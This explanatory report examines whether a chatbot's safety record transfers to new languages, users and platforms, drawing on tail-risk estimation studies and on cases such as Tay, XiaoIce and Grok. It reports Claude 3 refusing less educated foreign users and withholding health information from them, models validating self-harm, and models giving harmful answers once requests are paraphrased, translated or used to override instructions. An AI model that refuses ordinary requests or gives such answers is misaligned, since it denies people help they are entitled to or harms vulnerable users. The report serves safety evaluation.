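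The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

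In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether at least one query would produce such instructions more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Generating enough answers to find a one-in-10,000 failure takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the computation. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts estimates the original model's failure rate.

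The method was tested on five openly available models with 313 harmful requests. Its estimates mostly agreed with those from generating 10,000 answers to each request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show that a model that answers a request safely once may still answer it harmfully if asked many more times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

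Rewording a request could affect the chance of a harmful answer more than anything in the usage profile. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 19%. A classifier would put both versions in the same request class. Users in another population may word the same requests differently, and the first population's record would then give a poor estimate even if the topics matched exactly.

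Angell and colleagues report that they could reliably forecast the worst case among unseen requests, but the task was fairly easy. They pooled the paraphrases and randomly put 30% in the test set and 70% in the set to forecast, so almost every request in the set to forecast had paraphrases of itself in the test set.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a behaviour without access to the model's internals. The researchers use a fixed random procedure to produce short strings of text, send 1,000 of them to the model and keep the 100 that cause the most extreme behaviour. They make small changes to those 100 to produce a new set of 1,000, all at least as extreme as the least extreme of the 100, and repeat the process until enough prompts cause the behaviour of interest. Each round keeps the most extreme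 tenth, so if 41% of the prompts cause that behaviour after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 4.1 in 10,000.

That was their estimate of how often one model, Qwen3-14B, would fall into near-total repetition, and making the estimate took 3,700 prompts. They measured only repetition and extremely long answers, which waste computing power but are not dangerous in themselves. They checked the method against ordinary random sampling in four cases, and the average estimates fell within the margin of error each time. They do not claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than the ones they checked.

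When Eshra and colleagues changed how they produced the prompts, their estimate for the same model and behaviour changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The chance that Nemotron-Nano-9B would produce an extremely long answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. They conclude that such a probability depends on both the model and the set of prompts, and warn against treating their figures as estimates of how often a failure would happen in real use.

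### More queries from the same users

All three methods can extend the results of a small test to rarer failures or more queries, but they assume future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to later work. Angell and colleagues built the assumption into their random split, and Eshra and colleagues built it into their fixed procedure. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which would help with rare failures among the same users but would not show what different users will ask.

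The Jones forecast can be adjusted for a known change in the mix of users. In the invented example, one query in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1 in 60. Suppose all the riskiest queries come from people in crisis, and their share of use grows by a factor of 50, as it does for the example chatbot. Queries that used to make up one in 5 million would then make up one in 100,000. Extending the same pattern to 5 million queries gives a probability of about 1 in 8, which replaces 1 in 60 as the level that one query in 100,000 would exceed. The adjustment works only if people in crisis write the same kinds of message in both populations, which the paraphrasing results give good reason to doubt.

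Starting from the target population's own queries would be safer. The developer could measure elicitation probabilities offline, without waiting for failures or showing anyone an unsafe answer. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting queries from earlier use or a small beta test. A thousand queries would match their largest tests and would be far fewer than the 30,000 clean conversations that the rule of three requires for a limit of 100 per million. But the forecasts in those tests covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as they started from, and more than a quarter of the main forecasts were still wrong by more than a factor of ten.

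## Do models fail more often in other languages and for other kinds of user?

Models from 2023 were often far more likely to give harmful answers in other languages than in English. In the newest models the gap is usually small, and some do worse in English than in Arabic or Hindi. The evidence about children and people in crisis is more limited and less reassuring.

Researchers measure these gaps by giving the same model the same requests and changing only the language or what the model knows about the user. Most of the test requests are harmful, so failure rates are much higher than in everyday use, and the ratio between two groups' rates is more useful to a developer than the rates themselves. If a model handles the same requests badly twice as often in Hindi as in English, the risk bound for Hindi speakers has to be twice the bound for English speakers, even if both groups ask for the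 same things.

### The gap between English and other languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed for under 1% of harmful requests in English but for 79% after translation into low-resource languages, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. Applied to the English results alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4% on the failure rate, less than half the rate in the other languages. A small classifier judged the answers, so some of the 35 may have been misclassified.

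*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which people judged the answers, by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. The participants took about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and translated them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. For some languages they translated only part of the set, such as about a fifth for Cantonese. They gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptance rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English.

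The gap between languages varied a lot by subject and model. On attempts to override instructions, only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so a developer can't assume that a standard drop for Kiswahili applies to its own model. The results are provisional because the participants ran the tests only once in each language and had few people to check the answers.

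*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tests a more varied set of 14 models on 670 harmful prompts in each of four languages: English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A filter blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so their perfect scores don't measure the models' own behavior. The other 12 models scored about 0.04 lower on average in the other three languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, about 0.16, while three models scored slightly higher outside English. The published gaps are a quarter smaller because they compare English with the average of all four languages.

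Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for seven languages. The table shows how often that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harmful answer to a harmful request and how often they refused a harmless one.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful answers | Opus 4.6, needless refusals | Mythos Preview, harmful answers | Mythos Preview, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
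| English | 1.63% | 0.39% | 2.36% | 0.03% |
| French | 0.84% | 0.61% | 2.22% | 0.04% |
| Russian | 0.80% | 0.40% | 2.03% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 0.64% | 0.57% | 2.47% | 0.08% |
| Korean | 0.49% | 0.81% | 1.99% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.41% | 1.11% | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 0.29% | 1.09% | 2.10% | 0.05% |

Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers between five and six times as often in English as in Arabic. A developer with a clean record among Arabic speakers would have had to raise its risk bound before launching in English, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Opus 4.6 was probably just more cautious in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where it had low rates of harmful answers, because it also refused harmless requests most often in those languages. The low rates could also mean that the grader missed harmful answers in them. In Mythos Preview, the differences between languages in harmful answers and in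 refusals of harmless requests have almost disappeared.

Other models show the same pattern as Opus 4.6. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, using 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Refusals of medical questions have become rarer too. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions overall and none in Swahili.

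The better results come mostly from widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers some smaller ones, but it measures ability, not safety. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Bengali is 99.2% of its score in English, while the figure for the smaller Haiku 5.5 is 95.4%. If safety follows the same pattern, a company that enters new countries with a cheaper model may have a larger safety gap between English and the local language than it would with its best model.

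Outsiders often can't check whether a model fails more often in some languages than in others. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* combines several languages into one safety figure and gives it only as a change from the previous model. That figure can improve even if safety in one language gets worse.

### Why the language matters

The usual explanation is that developers have more safety training data in English than in other languages. Models also tend to be less capable in languages with little text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews evidence that they follow instructions less reliably in these languages, and this could include instructions about safety.

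*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tries to separate the causes with a statistical model. The chance of a harmful answer depends on four things:

- how robust the model is in general
- how difficult the request is in any language
- how difficult the language is for models in general
- how much extra difficulty a particular request has in a particular language

The extra difficulty was greatest in lower-resource languages and for physical harms such as theft and weapons. So a developer can't estimate its failure rates in Hindi by multiplying all its English rates by the same number. It needs a separate ratio for each class of request, and the most dangerous classes may have the largest ratios.

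Difficulty reading some scripts is unlikely to explain why models fail more often in some languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of 12 South Asian languages, ran 5,000 prompts through two standard programs that split text into pieces for a model, and neither produced any unknown pieces.

Translated tests can also cover the wrong harms. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to catch copyright violations involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping would have been fine there. Missing a real harm is more dangerous, and a translated test will miss any harm that the English original leaves out. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) notes that work on Chinese models found risks missing from English tests, including culturally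 specific misinformation.

People who speak several languages often mix them, and models do too. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language answers in every language except English and French. The two models sometimes confused Malay and Cantonese with related languages, and one answered a Telugu question partly in English, with invented facts about a film star. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective on mixed-language prompts as well as in lower-resource languages. A usage profile that assigns each conversation a single language would hide users who mix languages.

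### Graders and filters have language gaps too

Suppose the example chatbot fails twice as often in Hindi as in English, but its monitor catches only half as large a share of the failures in Hindi. Both languages will then show the same number of recorded failures per million conversations, and the developer may conclude that the launch in India has not changed the failure rate. To correct for missed failures, the developer needs a separate detection rate for each language.

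The joint exercise measured part of this problem by having a language model and people judge the same answers. They disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the model accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, a mistake that makes a safety record look cleaner than it is.

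Newer judges may be more consistent. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, GPT-5's judgments matched people's 93.4% of the time on average, with fairly stable results across ten languages. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o judged 60,000 answers. Its agreement with bilingual reviewers on a sample was about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, a judge can agree with people on most answers and still detect few of the harmful ones. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a judge that passes every answer will agree with people 99% of the time without detecting any harmful answers.

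A good score on translated tests may not carry over to local ones. In a safety report on GPT-5.2 and six other models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five of the models judge whether prompts and answers were safe. They report F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect judge and fall when a judge misses unsafe text or raises false alarms. On a standard test in 17 languages, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on prompts and between 0.75 and 0.77 on answers. On a test based on the rules of particular countries, its scores for judging answers ranged from 0.76 in English to 0.55 in Arabic and Hindi. French was nearly as low, at 0.57, so a lack of training text can't fully explain the low scores. Each language's test also reflected different rules, some of which may be harder to apply.

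Filters can be much worse. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the filter ShieldGemma flagged 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation and 3% of the Urdu ones. If it were the only monitor, the recorded failure rate could be twice as high in English even if the model failed equally often in both languages. But both records would be nearly useless for this kind of failure, since the filter missed at least 94% of the prompts in each language.

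Some filters do worse in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests filters with policies written for African countries, and two multilingual filters, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, missed more harmful content in English than in any other language tested. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that newer filters officially support 17 or even 119 languages, but that much of their training data is machine-translated from English. A long list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence that a filter will detect local harms.

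A model can also have a clean record because it is too incompetent to do harm. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how GPT-4o judged answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. In English, 9 of 314 answers were unsafe and none were invalid. In Swahili, 129 of 311 were unsafe and another 94 were invalid. A developer who logged only harmful answers would count those 94 as safe. If the developer then switched to a model with better Swahili, it could give coherent, harmful answers to some of the same prompts.

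### Users with less education or less fluent English

Even within English, a model may treat people differently depending on what it is told about them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. It compared their answers with and without a short biography of the user before each question, and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

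On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both. The effects were smaller and less consistent on the science questions. For highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

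Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them. Claude withheld answers about subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health from some less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. A safety record that counts only harmful answers would not show that someone was refused information about their own health, and it might count a refusal about nuclear power as a success.

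The biographies limit how far these results apply. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and the researchers say the biographies that models wrote may exaggerate stereotypes. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can build a similar picture of its user, so the design is less artificial now than it was in 2024.

More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of fluency without using biographies. For *Lost in Translation*, they varied features of non-native English, such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation, in real requests for help with writing, and gave the resulting 190,911 versions to 34 open models. The models' answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, though not its spelling mistakes, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. A badly organised cover letter is not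 a safety failure, but the same effect would matter more in an answer about medicine doses, which the study didn't test.

The fluency gap persists in models newer than those of 2024, at least for writing tasks in open models. Anthropic's recent tests found near-zero refusal rates, but they didn't vary the user's education, so they don't show whether the newest commercial models still refuse less educated users more often.

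### Children

A model can adjust its answer for a child only if it has some sign that the user is one. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested this with three versions of questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask: one with no sign of the user's age, one whose wording suggested a child, and one with the age stated. A language model scored the answers against a standard based on developmental psychology. Scores rose by between 8.6% and 46.8%, depending on the model, when the wording suggested a child, and by a further 9.9% to 30.4% when the age was stated.

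The models could therefore give children better answers than they did by default. But a child using an adult service has good reason not to mention their age, so they will tend to get the default answers. Some of these conversations may already be in a developer's adult record. The record is less useful for a launch to children than it might seem, because the developer can't tell how many children it includes or how their conversations went.

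Answer quality fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale in longer conversations, where a model played the child over several turns. Arif and colleagues also found that results varied across languages and countries, so a safety record among American children would be imperfect evidence about children elsewhere.

Other tests also show a gap. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) found that leading models were less safe with simulated younger users. In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025) ran separate tests for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 and found serious deficiencies in models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Simulated children, like invented crisis conversations, may be easier for a model to handle than real ones.

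*CAREBench* (2026) reports significant gaps in every current frontier model it tested. It distinguishes between a child who uses the model and an adult who wants its help to harm a child, and a high "child safety" score may reflect only one of these. Anthropic's single-request tests, for example, concern the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.9% of such requests (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). This result is good evidence that the model resists people who want to hurt children, but much weaker evidence of how well it would respond to a nine-year-old who asks whether to keep a secret from their parents.

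### People in crisis

Fable 5.1 handled users in crisis less reliably in whole conversations than in single messages. When Anthropic tested it with single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, 99.3% of its answers were harmless. In whole conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time (±14 percentage points). Another Claude model played the users in these conversations, based on descriptions written by experts.

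Anthropic's reviewers found that in some of the 40% of conversations that fell short, the model discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, but also acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions or validated a user's fears about seeking help. The reviewers considered such statements undesirable in any context, and their standard applied to every turn. Whether these statements count as failures for the example chatbot depends on how strictly its developer reads "encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it". A lenient reading could produce a clean record from the same conversations.

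It isn't clear that newer models are doing better. In April, Anthropic reported appropriate behaviour in 94% of such conversations for Mythos Preview, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. By September, the figure was 54% for Mythos 5 and 60% for Fable 5.1. The decline may not be real, because Anthropic updates its tests between reports and the samples are small, but there is no steady improvement like the one for languages.

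The 60% also applies only to the model on its own. In Anthropic's Claude app, where the model has standing instructions for handling these conversations, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 94% of them. Another company that builds a service on the same model can't assume the higher figure unless it adds comparable safeguards.

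## What happens when the platform and its norms change?

A chatbot's safety record depends partly on the product and country where people used it. For example, the instructions that help Claude handle crises in Anthropic's own app aren't included when another company builds a product with the model. Moderators, censors and private messaging can also keep a record clean, and a developer may not learn how much they contributed until it moves the chatbot somewhere without them. People in the new place may also count different things as failures.

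### From XiaoIce to Tay

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. Its developers reported that it had held more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015 (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that XiaoIce had some 40 million users, and that this success made the company wonder whether a similar bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment".

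Tay, a bot for Americans aged 18 to 24, was the first attempt to find out. According to Lee, Microsoft built in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 so the bot could reach many more people and learn from them.

Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft withdrew it. Lee blamed a small group of users for a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and admitted a "critical oversight" without explaining what it was. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that many of the attackers came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during testing on 30 March, and it tweeted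 about drugs.

It isn't clear that XiaoIce had a clean safety record, although people often tell this story as one of a safety record that failed to transfer. Lee's figure of 40 million measures popularity, and Microsoft asked whether Tay would captivate Americans, not whether it would be safe among them. Outsiders saw little of what XiaoIce said. Its users had publicly posted about 6 million sessions by August 2015, which would be fewer than one in 1,000 conversations if a session is the same thing as a conversation.

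The two bots were also different systems. In early 2016, XiaoIce retrieved its replies from databases of existing text. Microsoft didn't add a neural network that could write new ones until August 2017. Zhou and colleagues describe removing inappropriate content from these databases, keeping only replies that suited XiaoIce's character, and using a hand-written reply when the alternative might offend. Their account is from 2018, so some of these precautions may have been added after Tay. Tay learned from the people it talked to, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes it as first parroting other users and then producing offensive tweets of its own. XiaoIce also reused what its users wrote, but that text was cleaned before other users read it.

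XiaoIce's developers designed even its character around well-behaved users. They studied the conversations of millions of people and labelled as "desired" the users who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of these were young women, so the developers gave XiaoIce the persona of a sympathetic eighteen-year-old girl. This is a reasonable way to design a companion, but it prepares the bot poorly for users who want to make it say something vile.

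Microsoft had already taken XiaoIce abroad before Tay, launching it in Japan as Rinna by August 2015. A later American version ran on Facebook Messenger and was still active in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues report user numbers and conversation lengths for these launches but not failure rates, so the launches may have had failures too. Still, they make it hard to believe that American culture alone was enough to ruin a bot of this kind within a day.

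### Did censorship protect XiaoIce?

The best-known explanation for the difference, that Chinese censorship protected XiaoIce, came from journalists. Vanian wrote that the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to draw XiaoIce into offensive conversations, and that the bot had therefore learned from mostly inoffensive language. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of the website Ars Technica, who had a similar intuition that censorship, and the caution it teaches users, "may well protect the bot". Lee said only that AI systems learn from both good and bad interactions with people.

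Some of the protection was built into XiaoIce itself. In November 2016, reporters found that it avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and President Xi Jinping. Microsoft then confirmed that it filtered "a range of topics", but didn't list them (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). A developer can take a filter like this to another country, but not the censors, and the filter may be wrong for the new country.

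Private replies may also have helped. A person who provokes a bot in a private chat has no audience, whereas Tay's attackers could show the results publicly on Twitter. But users also added XiaoIce to 1.5 million group chats within 72 hours of its launch, and it talked to people on Weibo, a public network similar to Twitter.

Microsoft changed the software, the country and the platform between XiaoIce and Tay, and an organised group then attacked Tay. One failure can't show which change mattered most. The theory that censorship protected XiaoIce is still useful as a warning, because a developer's logs wouldn't show that kind of protection. If people are afraid to type a certain kind of request, the logs contain no examples of it, and the developer can't use them to put an upper limit on its failure rate.

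### Faults that the surroundings kept harmless

Engineers have documented this problem much more clearly in machines. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. In the standard account, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner explain that its maker, the Canadian company AECL, had reused software from earlier models. The earlier Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented a dangerous beam, but AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

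One software fault appeared when an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The machine could miss part of the correction and deliver a far stronger beam than prescribed. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before this happened there. By the rule of three, 500 safe treatments are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 in 1,000, so the clinic's record was weak evidence even for its own patients. The risk also grew as operators edited faster.

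The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. At a centre in Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then not for months. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist there, Frank Borger, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the hardware cut off the beam. Anyone who counted only injuries would have thought the software was safe, even though the blown fuses showed how often it failed.

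AECL made roughly this mistake in its 1983 safety analysis. It left out any remaining software errors on the grounds that testing on a simulator and use on treatment machines had already reduced them.

The arithmetic for a chatbot resembles the correction for missed failures, except that here the harm doesn't happen. If the surroundings stop a share b of dangerous replies, a clean record of N conversations limits only the replies that get through, so the upper bound without that protection is

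3 / ((1 − b) × N)

Suppose a filter on the source platform stopped 99% of the example chatbot's dangerous replies. After a million clean conversations, the bound is 3 per million with the filter but 300 per million without it, which is three times the developer's limit.

A developer that logged what the filter stopped could estimate the chatbot's own rate of dangerous replies much better, without guessing b. If reviewers confirm that the filter blocked 40 dangerous replies in those million conversations, and none got through, the chatbot's own rate was about 40 per million, with an upper bound of about 52.

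Ariane 5 is a harder case, because nobody had installed the protection that disappeared. The new rocket was expected to be no harsher on Ariane 4's inertial platform, but that expectation was wrong about one number. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a calculation that aligned the platform before launch. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight because Ariane 4 had once needed it to, and engineers were reluctant to change software that worked.

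Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that speed became too large for the software to store as a 16-bit number, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had already failed in the same way. Without guidance, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

Engineers had considered this type of error. They protected four of the seven values at risk and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three small. They were right about Ariane 4, whose gentler trajectory prevented the error, but more successful flights would not have revealed that safety depended on the trajectory.

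A new platform can also expose a chatbot to inputs that the old one lacked. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In a statement reposted by *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to the software around the bot, not the language model itself. For 16 hours, the update made the bot susceptible to existing X posts, including extremist ones. Willison (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI identified as the cause, including one to reflect the tone and language of the post being answered. A clean record for the same model in a private app would have come from conversations that contained no such posts to imitate.

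### Failures in one country only

Almost anyone would call Tay's tweets failures. Other replies break the rules in one country and would pass without comment in another.

In the summer of 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing, from its messaging service QQ after users shared screenshots of their political answers. Only XiaoBing was connected to XiaoIce, though some accounts call both bots its relatives. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, attributes BabyQ to a Chinese firm, Turing Robot, and XiaoBing to Microsoft. Goldkorn (2017), in *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room*, gives XiaoBing's Chinese name, which is the same as XiaoIce's, so XiaoBing was the QQ version of XiaoIce.

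According to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*, BabyQ answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing told users that its "China dream was to go to America". The evidence is mostly screenshots, which are easy to fake. However, when Reuters asked BabyQ about the party on its developer's website soon afterwards, the chatbot changed the subject, which suggests that somebody had adjusted it.

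The censorship that may have protected XiaoIce from abusive users also gave it more ways to fail. An American chatbot that said it dreamed of living in another country would be unlikely to make the news. If the QQ version had the filter that Microsoft had confirmed the previous November, the filter did not prevent XiaoIce from giving that answer.

Turkey blocked some of Grok's content in 2025, which some reports described as a ban on Grok. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), a court in Ankara blocked about 50 posts on 9 July for insulting President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison. The transport minister said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot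 Grok* (2025) found Grok still accessible there.

In September, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's account on X, but the order hadn't taken effect when Nazli (2025) reported it in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* adds that the block would not have affected the chatbot built into X. The same article links the July posts to a temporary change in Grok's filters, so they were not a problem only by local standards. xAI also called some of Grok's recent posts inappropriate.

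A developer that enters a country with stricter rules can rescore its old conversations under those rules. Suppose 200 of the example chatbot's million conversations were about the new country's leaders, and reviewers who know the local law find that 10 of the replies would be illegal there. The failure rate for these conversations is then 5%, where the developer had previously recorded no failures. If such conversations will make up 1% of use in the target population, the developer should expect about 500 illegal replies per million conversations. The estimate is rough, since people in that country will ask different questions in a different language, but it is far better than discovering the problem after launch.

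Breaking a local speech law isn't always a safety failure in the ordinary sense. Critics told Reuters that Turkey's law is often used to stifle dissent, and a bot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre satisfies the censor by withholding the truth from its user. Illegal replies and harmful replies should be counted separately, because a developer may reduce illegal replies by producing more harmful ones, and a combined total would hide this.

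### Grok's pictures of real people

In January 2026, people used Grok to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Indonesia became the first country to block it, and *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that Malaysia had done the same. On 15 January, the Philippines announced a ban, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

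The protection depended on where in the product people made a request. TechSpot (2026) reports that X's first restriction stopped only free users who asked Grok for an edit in a public reply. Image editing remained available on X's desktop site, in its app and in the separate Grok app. A count of bad images in public replies could therefore have fallen sharply while people made as many as before where nobody else could see the requests.

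X then made the protection depend on the country as well. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, it said it had stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A clean record from a country with the second block would be evidence about Grok and the block together, so it would show little about a country where X leaves the feature on.

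The governments in this case disagreed more about how much protection to demand than about the harm. Malaysia's regulator had found X's response insufficient (Bernama, 2026), and the Lowy Institute notes that the existing safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after the fact. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after X confirmed extra measures (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, but only conditionally and under strict supervision, according to Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards let users make sexualised images of people without their consent.

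### Testing without the old protections

Before relying on an old record, an assessor can list everything that might have prevented a failure in the source population, hidden it or limited its harm, and then check which of these the target platform lacks. The table gives examples and, for each, a way to test the chatbot without it.

| Protection in the old setting | What it may have kept out of the record | Test without it |
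|---|---|---|
| Censors or moderators deter users | Requests that people were afraid to make | Send those requests, in the new users' languages |
| A filter checks replies | Dangerous replies that it stopped | Replay old conversations with the filter off |
| The app adds standing instructions | Replies of the model on its own | Run the same conversations without the instructions |
| Replies are private | Provocation for an audience, and harm to people outside the chat | Put the bot in simulated public threads with several users |
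| The bot doesn't reuse users' words | One user's influence on replies to another | Let test accounts try to teach it, then question it from a new account |

The developer can run these tests offline, where no user sees the replies. Replaying conversations, as OpenAI does to forecast how new models will behave, would work especially well for testing the filter and the instructions, because the developer can compare the same conversations with and without them. The audience is harder to simulate. Microsoft tested Tay with diverse groups of people, but volunteers in a study have little reason to organise against a bot, and deliberate attacks need separate tests.

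Testing a chatbot by removing one protection at a time can give false reassurance. If a filter and a set of instructions each prevent the same failure, the chatbot will look safe when either one is removed and fail when both are. Five protections allow 32 combinations, but the assessor doesn't need to test them all. The most important test removes every protection that the target platform lacks and keeps the ones it has.

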